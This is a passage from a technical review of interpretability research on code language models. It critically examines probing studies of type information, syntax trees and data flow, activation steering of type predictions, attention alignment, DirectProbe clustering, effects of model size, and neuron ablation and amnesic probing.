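| Length of the method, in five ranges | 20.00 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 70.35 | 71.10 |
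| Kind of AST node | 5.00 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 92.55 | 85.50 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, from 0 to 9 | 10.00 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 40.80 | 46.70 |
| Invalid types | 50.00 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 90.10 | 97.20 |

Karmakar and Robbes describe the last task as semantic. They created the invalid examples by swapping neighbouring letters in the names of Java's primitive (built-in) types, such as `int` and `float`, so a method might declare a variable as `flaot`. The probe can detect this without any information about which values the variable holds, and a list of the possible misspellings would work just as well. GraphCodeBERT's 97.20% is therefore evidence that the model registers unusual spellings in code, not that it infers types.

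Training on code helped with this task. A probe on GraphCodeBERT trained on only 100 examples beat a probe on BERT trained on 10,000. BERT, which was trained on English, was surprisingly competitive on the other three tasks, and it scored higher than both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on AST nodes.

*INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) extended the work to 15 tasks and eight code models, again with BERT as the baseline. Three tasks concern tokens and length, six concern counts and complexity, and six concern whether a method contains an error. Four of the 15 tasks involve type names.

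| Task | Guessing | BERT | Best code model | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort keywords, operators and symbols into categories | 10% | 54.0% | 79.2% (CodeReviewer) | first |
| Detect a misspelled type | 50% | 89.9% | 95.9% (GraphCodeBERT) | first half |
| Detect a keyword replaced by a random one | 50% | 62.4% | 64.3% (GraphCodeBERT) | middle |
| Detect a keyword replaced by one of the same category | 50% | 61.5% | 65.0% (CodeT5) | last |

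In the first task, primitive types are one of the categories, and the probe is tested on words that aren't in its training data. For example, it might train on `int` and `double` and then have to place `float` in the same category. CodeReviewer, a model trained on code changes, beat BERT by 25 points here. This suggests that code models represent the names of types as a group, which is useful for inferring types but doesn't require inferring them.

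The last task comes closest to type checking. Changing `double price = 2.5` to `int price = 2.5` creates an error that can be detected only by comparing the declared type with the value. Detection of these errors improved almost steadily up to the last layers, while misspellings were easiest to detect in the first half of the layers. But the best accuracy was only 65.0%, and five of the eight code models did worse than BERT. The test set contained only 2,000 methods, so the 3.5-point lead over BERT for the best of eight models is not much larger than chance could produce.

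The low scores don't show that type information is missing either. Some replacements leave the code valid. For example, Java accepts both `int n = 3` and `double n = 3`, but if the original was `int n = 3`, the task would label the `double` version as incorrect. Other replacements, such as `throws` in place of `assert`, don't involve types. The probe also received only one summary vector for the whole method, and a single wrong keyword may barely change that vector.

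Across all 15 tasks, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT did best, while PLBART, JavaBERT and CodeBERTa did worse than BERT. The code models did worst on structure. The best of them reached 39.5% on cyclomatic complexity, compared with 34.6% for BERT. Karmakar and Robbes conclude that a model's training tasks matter, because models trained on tasks designed for code tended to score higher.

### A direct probe for types

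Gorgone and Carcassi generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Every program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of its name missing. Such a program could look like this in Python, with a question mark for the missing part.

```
1   def f_a(p):
2       return p * 0.5
3   def f_b(q):
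4       return len(q)
5   k = 417
6   r = f_?(k)
```

Only `f_a` accepts a number, so the missing letter is `a`, the argument has type `int`, and the result has type `float`. Linear probes had to predict the letter and both types. The possible types were strings, Booleans, integers, floats, and lists of each. The two models were CodeLlama and SantaCoder, a decoder-only model with 1.1 billion parameters.

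The probes used the hidden state of a marker token, the last token before the model fills the gap. This token is the same in every program, so its embedding contains nothing about the argument. Any type information in its hidden state must have come from other tokens through attention.

The study reports selectivity, which here is close to accuracy minus chance. Names and literal values were random in every program, so the probes could not learn the control labels, and control accuracy stayed near chance. The maximum selectivity is therefore about 50 for the choice of function and 87.5 for the types. Each cell below gives selectivity at the best layer of CodeLlama, then of SantaCoder, for probes trained and tested on the same kind of program.

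| Predicted property | Java | Annotated Python | Plain Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function called | 50 / 47 | 47 / 43 | 12 / 4 |
| Type of the argument | 87 / 87 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 85 |
| Type of the result | 91 / 83 | 83 / 79 | 44 / 40 |

The 91 is above the stated maximum, which is possible only if control accuracy fell below chance in that case.

Probes recovered the argument's type almost perfectly, and were about 97% accurate even in plain Python. This is good evidence that the models carry type information from one place to another. It's weaker evidence that they infer types, because a literal's form often reveals its type, as with the quotation marks around a string or the point in a decimal number. In the example, the model only has to connect `k` with `417`.

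Predicting the type of the result should be a better test of the rule for function calls, but only in plain Python, because Java declares that type at the call, as in `double r = f_?(k)`, and so does annotated Python. In plain Python, the selectivities of 44 and 40 correspond to accuracies of roughly 57% and 53%, and a probe could do about as well without the rule. If the hidden state contained the return types of both functions but not which one fits the argument, picking one at random would be right at least half the time. The poor scores on the function itself, about 62% and 54%, fit this explanation. So the plain Python results do not yet show that the models apply the rule.

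Gorgone and Carcassi also tested probes on a language they had not been trained on. For the argument's type, probes trained on plain Python reached a selectivity of 47 on Java with CodeLlama and 73 with SantaCoder. Probes trained on Java reached 73 and 64 on plain Python, respectively. The programs in the two languages never shared exact names or values, so memorised strings can't explain the transfer. The form of literals could explain some of it, since both languages put strings in quotation marks. It can't explain as much for lists, because the generated Java programs build them with a function call, `Arrays.asList`, while Python uses square brackets.

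To test reliance on names, the researchers gave variables names that contradict their types, such as `var_float` for a whole number. In plain Python, selectivity for the argument's type fell from 84 to 61 with CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 with SantaCoder, so most of the type information was still readable when the name suggested another type. Misleading names also interfered when the program stated the type. In annotated Python, CodeLlama's selectivity fell from 86 to 64. Some of this loss may come from the probes, which were trained on normal programs and had never seen misleading names.

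Selectivity peaked between layers 11 and 16 of SantaCoder's 24 and between layers 14 and 18 of CodeLlama's 32. In the first version of the experiment, the software split CodeLlama's marker into four ordinary tokens, and correcting this raised the scores. The study has no untrained baseline.

### Editing programs until the prediction breaks

Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied real code in Python and TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Both languages are gradually typed, meaning programmers can annotate some variables and leave others untyped. The model has to fill in one missing annotation, such as the type of `limit` in `cap_value`. No algorithm can do this in every case, and more than one answer is often acceptable because the type `any` allows every value.

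A decoder-only model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, but the evidence for a parameter's type usually comes after the annotation, in the function body. For models trained to fill gaps, the researchers therefore moved the text that follows the gap ahead of the point where the model writes its answer, so that the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole program. For models trained to follow instructions, they included the program in a request instead.

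Lucchetti and Guha began with programs for which the model predicted the right type. They then applied four kinds of edits that change neither what the program does nor which type is correct.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `limit` becomes `tmp` everywhere |
| Remove another annotation | `x: int` becomes `x` |
| Rename a type defined in the program | the class `Point` becomes `Type0` |
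| Rename a built-in type | `T1 = int`, and then `x: T1` |

The researchers made the edits one at a time in random order, had the model predict the type again after each edit, and stopped at the first mistake. In one 70-line Python program, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to cause a mistake. The model now predicted `Repository`, a type it had made up, instead of `dict`, Python's type for a table of keys and values.

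Each such program gives a pair: the version p⁺ that the model gets right and the edited version p⁻ that it gets wrong. The researchers recorded the hidden state A_ℓ at layer ℓ for the last token before the prediction, and averaged the differences over all pairs in a set D:

v_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ (A_ℓ(p⁺) − A_ℓ(p⁻))

This average is the steering vector, v_ℓ. When the model processes a new edited program, the researchers add v_ℓ to the last token's hidden state at layer ℓ and let the remaining layers run as usual. This method, called activation steering, worked best when they applied it at five adjacent layers, each with its own vector.

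The steering experiments used StarCoderBase with 1 and 7 billion parameters, CodeLlama Instruct 7B, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. Each test set had 100 programs that the model got wrong without steering, so accuracy started at zero. In TypeScript, steering restored the original type in 50% to 60% of the programs when the set included all kinds of edits, and in up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Adding the steering vector worked best in the later middle layers.

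Adding almost any vector to a hidden state can change a prediction, and some of the changed predictions will be correct by chance, so the researchers repeated the test with random vectors. An earlier version of the same paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024), gives the figures for the two StarCoderBase models. The table shows the percentage of predictions that steering corrected, with the random-vector result in brackets.

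| Edits | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 24 (17) | 29 (26) | 20 (11) | 26 (9) |
| Removed annotations | 48 (20) | 41 (31) | 49 (11) | 39 (18) |
| Renamed types | 90 (10) | 75 (11) | 84 (7) | 69 (7) |
| All kinds | 36 (16) | 51 (11) | 50 (10) | 40 (4) |

The steering vector beat the random one in every case, by a very large margin when the edit renamed types. When the edit renamed variables, the smaller model's margin was only 7 points in Python and 3 in TypeScript, and a 3-point gap on 539 test programs could be chance.

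Vectors from one language also worked in the other. On Python programs with renamed types, the 1B model reached 85% accuracy with a TypeScript vector and 90% with a Python vector. The vectors transferred less well when the programs contained all kinds of edits. Accuracy on Python was then 27% with the TypeScript vector and 36% with the Python vector, while accuracy on TypeScript was 34% with the Python vector and 51% with the TypeScript vector. The 2025 version reports comparable accuracy with either vector for Qwen 2.5 Coder on Python, and similar results for the other models.

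Steering almost always helped more than putting two solved examples of edited programs in the prompt. One pass of fine-tuning on Python programs with renamed types brought the 1B model to about the same accuracy as steering did.

Some of the remaining errors are valid types, because the test accepts only the original annotation even when another type would also pass the type checker. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering repaired fewer predictions where more of the wrong answers were already type-correct before steering (r = −0.687). Many of those answers were less precise than the original annotation, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`, and steering did not make them more precise.

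### Was the type in the hidden states all along?

The edits leave the correct type unchanged, so a model that relied only on the program's meaning would not have made these mistakes. Lucchetti and Guha argue that the models have learned a robust way to predict types, but that it fails to activate when the code looks unusual. They favor this over another explanation, that the models had learned only to associate names with types.

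The best argument for their view is that they add the same vectors to every program. No type appears more than four times in a test set of 100, so a vector that only favoured `str` or `int` could repair only a few predictions. The information about which type is right must come from the program, or from what the model has memorised of it. The vectors also transfer between languages, so they are unlikely to store particular names.

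However, steering works best when the edits rename only types. Every variable then keeps its original name, so a steered model could still guess `int` from `count`. When the variables' own names are gone, steering repairs only 20% to 29% of the predictions, and a random vector achieves some of that. This pattern suggests that the models rely heavily on variable names and that steering mostly helps them ignore other distractions.

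Lucchetti and Guha note that most of the models had the original files in their training data, so steering may work partly by offsetting the effect of the edits and letting the model reproduce memorized annotations. A useful control would be a vector computed from edited programs that the model still gets right, which would capture the effect of unusual code without the effect of a wrong prediction. If this vector repaired as many errors as the original steering vector, the original would have little to do with types specifically.

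The study also limits its test set to programs where the edits eventually mislead the model. The results therefore show that such failures exist in all five models, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

A successful repair does not prove that the hidden state already contained the right type. The steering vector enters at the middle layers, and later layers can still collect information from the rest of the program, so steering may start a computation that would otherwise not have run. A type probe on the edited programs could separate the two cases. If the probe found the right type before steering, the model had represented the type but failed to use it. If it found the type only in later layers after steering, the model had been able to compute the type but had not done so.

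## Do larger code models hold more of this structure, and why do studies disagree?

Existing studies don't establish whether larger code models encode more or less of a program's structure. Anand and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less than models with a few hundred million, but their own figures support this only for some tasks and layers. They also argued that earlier researchers, including Wan and colleagues, had reached misleading conclusions because of arbitrary settings. Part of that criticism is right, but the rest comes from comparing measurements of different things.

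### Attention weights and the syntax tree

Besides the probes and trees described earlier, Wan and colleagues measured how well attention weights match the syntax tree. They treated two tokens as related if they have the same parent in the tree, and counted a weight as strong if it was above a threshold of 0.3. The score of an attention head is then

(strong weights between related tokens) / (all strong weights)

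On 5,000 code snippets, CodeBERT's best attention head (layer 11, head 1) scored 67.25% and GraphCodeBERT's (layer 12, head 9) scored 59%. Wan and colleagues concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers, but left the effect of the threshold to future work.

Anand and colleagues examined that effect on 3,000 Python functions and found that a threshold of 0.3 discards more than 99.5% of all attention weights. In CodeBERT, only 0.14% of the weights are above it. This is largely because each token's attention weights add up to 1, so at most three of them can exceed 0.3. In a function of 200 tokens, at least 98.5% of a head's weights must therefore fall below the threshold.

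The more serious problem is that Wan and colleagues' score measures only precision. It counts how many strong weights connect related tokens, but not how many related tokens lack a strong weight between them. Anand and colleagues therefore used the F-score, which also includes recall. For most heads it was highest at a threshold of 0.05. The heads with the best F-score in each layer covered at most about 40% of the syntactic relations and 55% of the data-flow relations. In encoder models, the match got worse in deeper layers, the opposite of what Wan and colleagues had reported.

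Anand and colleagues infer from these figures that attention doesn't encode most relations in code. But each figure describes a single head, and CodeBERT has 144. Two heads that each cover a different 40% of the relations would cover 80% together. The combined recall of several heads would be a better measure, but only if reported with precision, because enough heads together will connect almost every pair of tokens.

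They also object that a head can get high precision just by attending to the next token. They argue that neighbouring tokens are always syntactically related unless a line break separates them, and they show a high-precision CodeBERT head that mostly attends this way. However, Wan and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't count adjacent tokens as related. In their formula, a strong weight between neighbours adds to the denominator and never to the numerator. A head that attended only to the next token would score close to zero, so this behaviour can't explain the 67.25% unless their software departed from the formula.

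They also measured how much each head's attention weights vary between programs at the same positions. The weights of a head that follows position alone hardly vary, but those of CodeBERT's best head varied a lot.

The premise about neighbouring tokens is also too strong. The function `cap_value` has 20 pairs of neighbours on the same line, but only ten of those pairs share a parent in tree-sitter's tree. In `if y > limit:`, for example, `if` and `y` are neighbours, but only `y` belongs to the comparison. Those ten pairs are still more than half of the function's 19 related pairs, so a head that always attended to the next token would find a larger share of the relations in `cap_value` than the best heads found in real code. One short function can't serve as a baseline, but it suggests that recall needs a comparison with simple positional rules too.

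Anand and colleagues claim more specifically that attention connects keywords and symbols with each other, and identifiers with each other, but not keywords and symbols with identifiers. As evidence, they counted the edges they would have to add or delete to turn a head's attention graph into the syntax graph. The count was 1.5 to 2 times higher for the full syntax graph than for a version containing only the relations among keywords and symbols.

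An attention graph with no edges would show the same pattern, because matching the full graph requires adding more edges. In `cap_value`, it would need 5 added edges to match the reduced graph and 19 to match the full one. The comparison therefore can't show that one kind of relation is rarer in attention than another, though separate recall figures for each kind would.

### Probing without a trained classifier

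Anand and colleagues wanted to analyze the hidden states without assuming a linear encoding, so they used *DirectProbe*, which Zhou and Srikumar (2021) had developed for English. Zhou and Srikumar wanted an alternative to trained probes, whose results depend on the type of classifier and on chance. On one task about the meaning of prepositions, the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between training runs.

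DirectProbe sorts the labelled vectors into clusters as follows:

1. Each vector starts as a cluster of its own.
2. The algorithm finds the two closest clusters with the same label and merges them, unless the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label.
3. It repeats this until no more merges are possible.

Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. To test for overlap, the algorithm looks for a vector w and a number b such that

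w·x + b ≥ 1 for every x in the first cluster
w·x + b ≤ −1 for every x in the second cluster

If the clusters exist, a flat boundary separates them and their hulls don't overlap. A new example then receives the label of the nearest cluster. Wu and colleagues later used this method to compare CodeSSM with a transformer.

The number of clusters shows whether the labels are linearly separable. If a flat boundary can perfectly separate every pair of labels, each label has exactly one cluster, so more clusters than labels means that at least two labels can't be separated this way.

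This test is extremely sensitive to exceptions. Zhou and Srikumar applied it to 17 part-of-speech tags and got 17 clusters for four of their five models, but 1,487 for RoBERTa-large. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training examples for that model, so only a few points had broken up the clusters.

### Do extra clusters mean a non-linear encoding?

Anand and colleagues used DirectProbe on pairs of tokens in three tasks. The first was to predict the type of data-flow edge between two identifiers, and the second was to predict whether a keyword and another token have the same parent in the syntax tree. For both, they concatenated the two hidden states. The third was to predict the distance between a keyword and another token in the tree, from 2 to 6 steps, and for this they subtracted one hidden state from the other. They usually found about twice as many clusters as labels. They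 concluded that code models encode these relations non-linearly, so simple probes are not enough to study them.

For data flow, the extra clusters are mostly trivial. The task has three labels, and CodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5, PLBART and the small version of CodeT5+ each had four clusters in the last layer. The fourth cluster in each model contained only one pair out of 3,600. Zhou and Srikumar say that clusters of one or two points can be treated as noise. Without that pair, flat boundaries would separate the three labels perfectly.

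That wouldn't prove much either, because vectors with many dimensions are easy to separate. A classical result in geometry shows that a flat boundary can nearly always separate randomly labelled points if there are clearly fewer than twice as many points as dimensions. Two joined CodeBERT vectors have 1,536 dimensions, which puts the limit at about 3,070 points. Any two data-flow labels together have only about 2,400 training pairs, so random labels would probably pass the test too. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021), which proposes a different measure of how well a network separates classes, also warns that linear separability becomes trivial in enough dimensions.

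Extra clusters can also result from the way the two vectors are combined. The four pairs in `cap_value` that no linear probe can label correctly are also a problem for DirectProbe. Two of them connect `x` and `limit` to their parameters, and the other two are crossed. If the vectors are joined end to end, the midpoint between the two connected pairs is

((x + limit)/2, (parameter x + parameter limit)/2)

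and the midpoint between the two crossed pairs is exactly the same. The hulls of "comes from" and "no edge" therefore overlap at this point, no matter how well the model encodes data flow.

Subtraction causes a similar problem. If a sample contains the pair `if` and `return` in both orders, the two differences are a − b and b − a, and their midpoint is zero. If another label also contains a reversed pair, both hulls include the zero vector, and no flat boundary can separate them. Reversed pairs are possible when the second token can be anything, including another keyword, but not when it must be an identifier. The results fit this explanation. In the last layer, the eight models that Anand and colleagues compare had 9 to 13 clusters for the five distances when the second token could be anything, but only 5 to 7 when it was an identifier. The four largest models had exactly five clusters with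 identifiers, which indicates a linear encoding under the researchers' rule.

The probes that Anand and colleagues criticise are also linear in a different sense. The structural probe of Wan and colleagues and the AST-Probe apply a linear map to each token's hidden state and then square the distance between the results, so the final score is not a linear function of the two hidden states. Such a probe may recover much of a tree even when a linear classifier on concatenated or subtracted vectors fails.

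Anand and colleagues plotted hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep nearby points together. Tokens grouped by type, with all the colons together for example, rather than by syntactic relation. They took this to contradict the earlier probing results, but t-SNE uses distances between complete hidden states, and token type can dominate those distances even if a smaller part of the vector describes the syntax tree.

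### Is a poorly encoded relation missing?

The table shows how often DirectProbe predicted the right distance in the syntax tree, using the last layer of GraphCodeBERT and of CodeGen, a decoder-only model with 3.7 billion parameters.

| Model and second token | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, any token | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
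| GraphCodeBERT, identifier | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| CodeGen, any token | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| CodeGen, identifier | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Anand and colleagues describe the accuracy beyond two steps as poor. They conclude that the hidden states don't encode enough information to predict the distance, and so don't distinguish between types of identifiers or between similar syntactic forms. In a function definition, for example, the function's name is two steps from `def`, an ordinary parameter is three, and a parameter with a default value is four.

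The five distances were equally common in the data, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. The lowest accuracy in the table is 0.48, more than twice that, which is evidence that the models encode some of the information. The results would support "not encoded" only if accuracy were close to chance or to a baseline without context.

The study has no such baseline for the hidden states, so it is also hard to say how much the models contribute. Some of the accuracy must come from the tokens themselves. For example, an `if` and its colon are always two steps apart, so a lookup table could give the right distance. Such shortcuts are less useful when the second token is an identifier, because names vary. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy is lower in that case, but CodeGen's is not.

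GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on data flow ranges from 0.71 for "no edge" to 0.94 for "comes from", also far above the 0.33 that guessing would give.

### Testing the claim about size

Anand and colleagues base their claim about large models on both attention and hidden states. The next table shows their hidden-state accuracies, averaged over the labels of each task. The middle layer is layer 5 for GraphCodeBERT and the smallest CodeT5+, layer 8 for CodeGen, layer 9 for CodeT5, layer 10 for the encoder of the 2-billion-parameter CodeT5+, and layer 12 for the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+.

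| Model | Parameters | Distance to any token, last layer | Distance to an identifier, last layer | Distance to an identifier, middle layer | Data flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| CodeT5 | 220 million | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| CodeT5+ | 220 million | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| CodeT5+ | 770 million | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
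| CodeT5+ (encoder) | 2 billion in total | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| CodeGen | 3.7 billion | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The first column of results supports the claim, since the two largest models score about 15 points below GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The other columns support it much less. CodeGen matches GraphCodeBERT in the last layer on distances to identifiers, where Anand and colleagues consider the models weakest. All three larger models beat CodeT5 on data flow.

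The two smaller versions of CodeT5+ allow the cleanest comparison because they come from the same family. The larger of the two has 3.5 times as many parameters, but its last-layer scores are 1 to 3 points lower. With test sets of 900 to 1,300 pairs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The 2-billion-parameter version of CodeT5+ is a poor test of a large model, because its encoder has the same architecture as a 350-million-parameter model and most of the full model's parameters are in the decoder. Anand and colleagues also probed the decoder, which did worse than the encoder on tree distances, averaging 0.51 for identifiers in its middle layer.

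This model's results depend heavily on which layer is probed. The encoder's last layer recognised that a keyword and another token do not share a parent in only 48% of cases, slightly below chance. Layer 10 did so in 84%, close to the 87% of GraphCodeBERT's fifth layer. The study's main results come from last layers, which can lose information that is easy to find in earlier ones. Comparisons between models should therefore use each model's best layer, chosen on separate data, as Troshin and Chirkova did.

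CodeGen has another disadvantage because it is a decoder-only model. Anand and colleagues illustrate the distance task with the following two lines:

```
if var1:
if var1 == var2:
```

`if` and `var1` are two steps apart in the first line and three in the second. A decoder-only model computes the hidden states of `if` and `var1` before it has processed the colon or the `==`. If the preceding code is the same, these hidden states are identical in both programs, so no probe could tell them apart. The same is true of parameters with default values, because the `=` comes after the name. The information may well be present at a later token that the probe didn't use, such as the colon.

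The attention scores may have a similar bias. Tokens in a decoder-only model can't attend to later tokens, so if the syntax graph includes each relation in both directions, recall can't exceed 50%.

Vector length also affects the comparison. CodeGen's 3.7 billion parameters are spread over 16 layers, which implies hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, five times CodeBERT's 768. DirectProbe assigns a new example to the nearest cluster and weights every dimension equally when measuring distance. Any extra information in a longer vector that is unrelated to syntax would add noise to the distances. Longer vectors also usually need more training examples, but all models had the same 5,200 training pairs for the distance task. A probe that first selects a limited number of directions, as the AST-Probe does, would reduce this problem.

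Some models scored lower after further training for a specific purpose. CodeT5 averaged 0.61 on distances to identifiers, but 0.53 after fine-tuning for code summarisation. CodeRL, a larger version of CodeT5 trained with rewards for passing tests, scored 0.57, compared with 0.59 for the model it started from. Anand and colleagues take these drops as a sign that fine-tuned and larger models rely on shortcuts and memorised code. A simpler explanation for the drop after fine-tuning is that a model keeps only what its new task needs. Troshin and Chirkova had also found that fine-tuned models did worse on syntax.

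Other studies don't show a clear effect of size either. Ma and colleagues found no large advantage for StarCoder and CodeLlama over models with a few hundred million parameters. Gorgone and Carcassi could read an argument's type from SantaCoder about as easily as from the much larger CodeLlama. None of these comparisons isolates size, because the models also differ in training data, architecture and training tasks. A better test would compare different sizes of model from one family with the same architecture and training data, using the best layer for each size and a baseline for each vector length.

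### Extra capacity in small networks

*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) examined four much smaller networks, none of them transformers, and varied their size while keeping the training data and architecture fixed. Two of the networks detect duplicate code and two write summaries. All four receive a syntax tree or control-flow graph as input, so they don't have to work out the structure from tokens. The study tests how much of that structure remains in their internal vectors.

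The probe is based on the AST-Probe but predicts different lists: each node's position, its children's positions (or its links, in a control-flow graph), and its label. The researchers then increased the number of units in the layers they probed and retrained the networks. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Network | Units | Position | Children or links | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
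| AST-NN (duplicates in C) | 128 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| | 256 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| | 512 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| FuncGNN (duplicates in Java) | 512 | 43.4 | 98.5 | 39.3 |
| | 1,024 | 44.2 | 98.6 | 39.9 |
| SummarizationTF (summaries of Java) | 512 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| | 1,024 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| | 2,048 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| CodeSumDRL (summaries of Python) | 512 | 41.6 | 33.9 | 28.1 |
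| | 1,024 | 50.4 | 42.8 | 36.7 |
| | 2,048 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| | 4,096 | 43.7 | 40.2 | 34.3 |

Doubling the number of units helped AST-NN and CodeSumDRL, but further increases brought no gain and then a loss. Majdinasab and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, which is plausible because the amount of training data stayed the same. Developers of large language models usually increase model size and training data together, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when a code model grows from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

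The training task strongly affects which structure a model's vectors preserve. FuncGNN is trained to estimate how many changes would turn one control-flow graph into another, and its vectors preserve the graph's links almost perfectly, but not the positions or labels of its nodes. A probe couldn't rebuild the syntax tree from AST-NN's vectors, but a simpler probe could tell whether a node has any children in 99.2% of cases for C and 97.5% for Java. Majdinasab and colleagues conclude that a network can perform its task with an abstraction of the syntax. The evidence would be stronger with a majority-class score for comparison, because accuracy on a yes-or-no question can be high just because one answer is very common.

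### Syntax and meaning across the layers of two larger models

The largest model in any of these studies is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, which first appeared in 2025 and was published in July 2026, examines it together with Llama-3.1-8B, a general model from Meta. Both models are decoder-only. The study trained a linear probe at every layer to predict each token's AST node type, using solutions to programming problems in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript.

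Accuracy dipped between the early and upper layers, most deeply around layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen. In CodeBERT and similar encoders, by contrast, the AST-Probe worked best in the middle layers.

These results may not conflict, because the tasks are different. The type of a token's node often follows from the token itself, as with `return`, while rebuilding a tree depends on context. The early layers stay close to the token embeddings, so a probe there can do well by recognising the token. If token identity is harder to read in the middle layers, node-type accuracy will fall even if those layers contain more information about the tree. Hewitt and Liang suggested the same explanation for ELMo's second layer. The neuron study has no control task or lookup baseline that could test this explanation.

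A second experiment in the same study supports the idea that the middle layers depend less on the wording of the code. The researchers replaced all user-defined names in a function with random strings of two to seven characters, and kept the new version only if it still passed its tests. They averaged the hidden states over each version and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity was highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and stayed high in layers 31 to 43 of Qwen. These layers, which the researchers call concept layers, also produced similar vectors for solutions to the same problem in different programming languages.

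A test on code clones, which are programs that do the same thing, suggests that these layers give more similar vectors to clones than to unrelated programs. High similarity between clones alone would not show this, because the layers could give similar vectors to all programs. The researchers classified two programs as clones if their similarity exceeded a threshold, which works only if unrelated programs are less similar. The F1 score peaked at layer 9 of Llama (0.823) and layer 38 of Qwen (about 0.86), both inside the concept layers. Asking the models directly whether two programs were equivalent gave 0.684 and 0.768.

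The renaming test uses one average vector per function, so it doesn't show whether the syntax tree or the data-flow edges remain readable after renaming. The researchers could find out by running their node-type probe on the renamed functions.

The study also looked for neurons that matter for only one programming language. Its score for a neuron is the average of

|activation| × |gradient of the loss with respect to the activation|

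over code in that language. The score is high if the neuron is active and a small change in its activation would affect the model's predictions. To count as specific to a language, a neuron needed a score there at least 1.5 times as high as in any other language. The researchers then set the selected neurons to zero and let the model write programs, with three attempts per problem.

Switching off 4,656 Python neurons in Llama, about 0.3% of the total, reduced the share of Python problems solved from 46.3% to 7.9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced it only to 37.8%. Switching off the Python neurons also reduced the share of JavaScript problems solved, from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen, switching off the Python neurons hardly affected JavaScript. The two models thus seem to separate the languages differently, although they differ in training data as well as size. The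 experiment also doesn't show what the neurons do, since writing Python requires knowing its keywords and standard functions as well as its grammar.

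## Does a code model use the structure that a probe finds?

Probes have the opposite limitation to the experiment on Python neurons. They identify a fact about a program in the hidden states but don't show that the model needs it. Researchers have rarely combined probing with such interventions to study syntax trees or data flow in pretrained code models. The closest experiments use bracket strings, small artificial programs and English sentences. Removing a structure that a probe had found ruined the model's predictions in some of these experiments and changed almost nothing in others.

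### Present, readable and used

A probe score by itself is evidence only that some information is present. The claim that the model's later layers can read that information is stronger, and the claim that the model's output depends on it is stronger still.

Suppose a probe on the returned `y` in `cap_value` finds that the value of `y` may come from line 4. The model may still not use this link. The probe has its own weights, so it may rely on a direction in the vector that the later layers ignore. Or the later layers may be able to read the link but not need it, because the name `y` is already enough to predict the next token. To show that the model uses the link, a researcher has to change it in the hidden state and see whether the prediction changes. This is difficult because everything else in the hidden state has to stay the same.

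### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed one property at a time from BERT's hidden states and measured how well BERT still predicted words. If the rows of a matrix U have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and span the probe's directions, the removal is

h′ = h − UᵀUh

For example, the hidden state h = (2, 1, 5) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the probe direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting 2u from h gives (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has no component along u. Removing the component along u from every token's hidden state means that a probe that uses only u gets zero for every token, but it also removes anything else that the model stored along u.

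Removing the directions that one probe uses is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in the remaining directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this with a new classifier until the classifier barely beats always guessing the most common class.

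Removing any directions can do damage, so they repeated each removal with the same number of random directions. They also gave BERT the removed labels as extra input and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the damage. The table shows the results in percent. BERT started at 94% because it could see the words it had to predict.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
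|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

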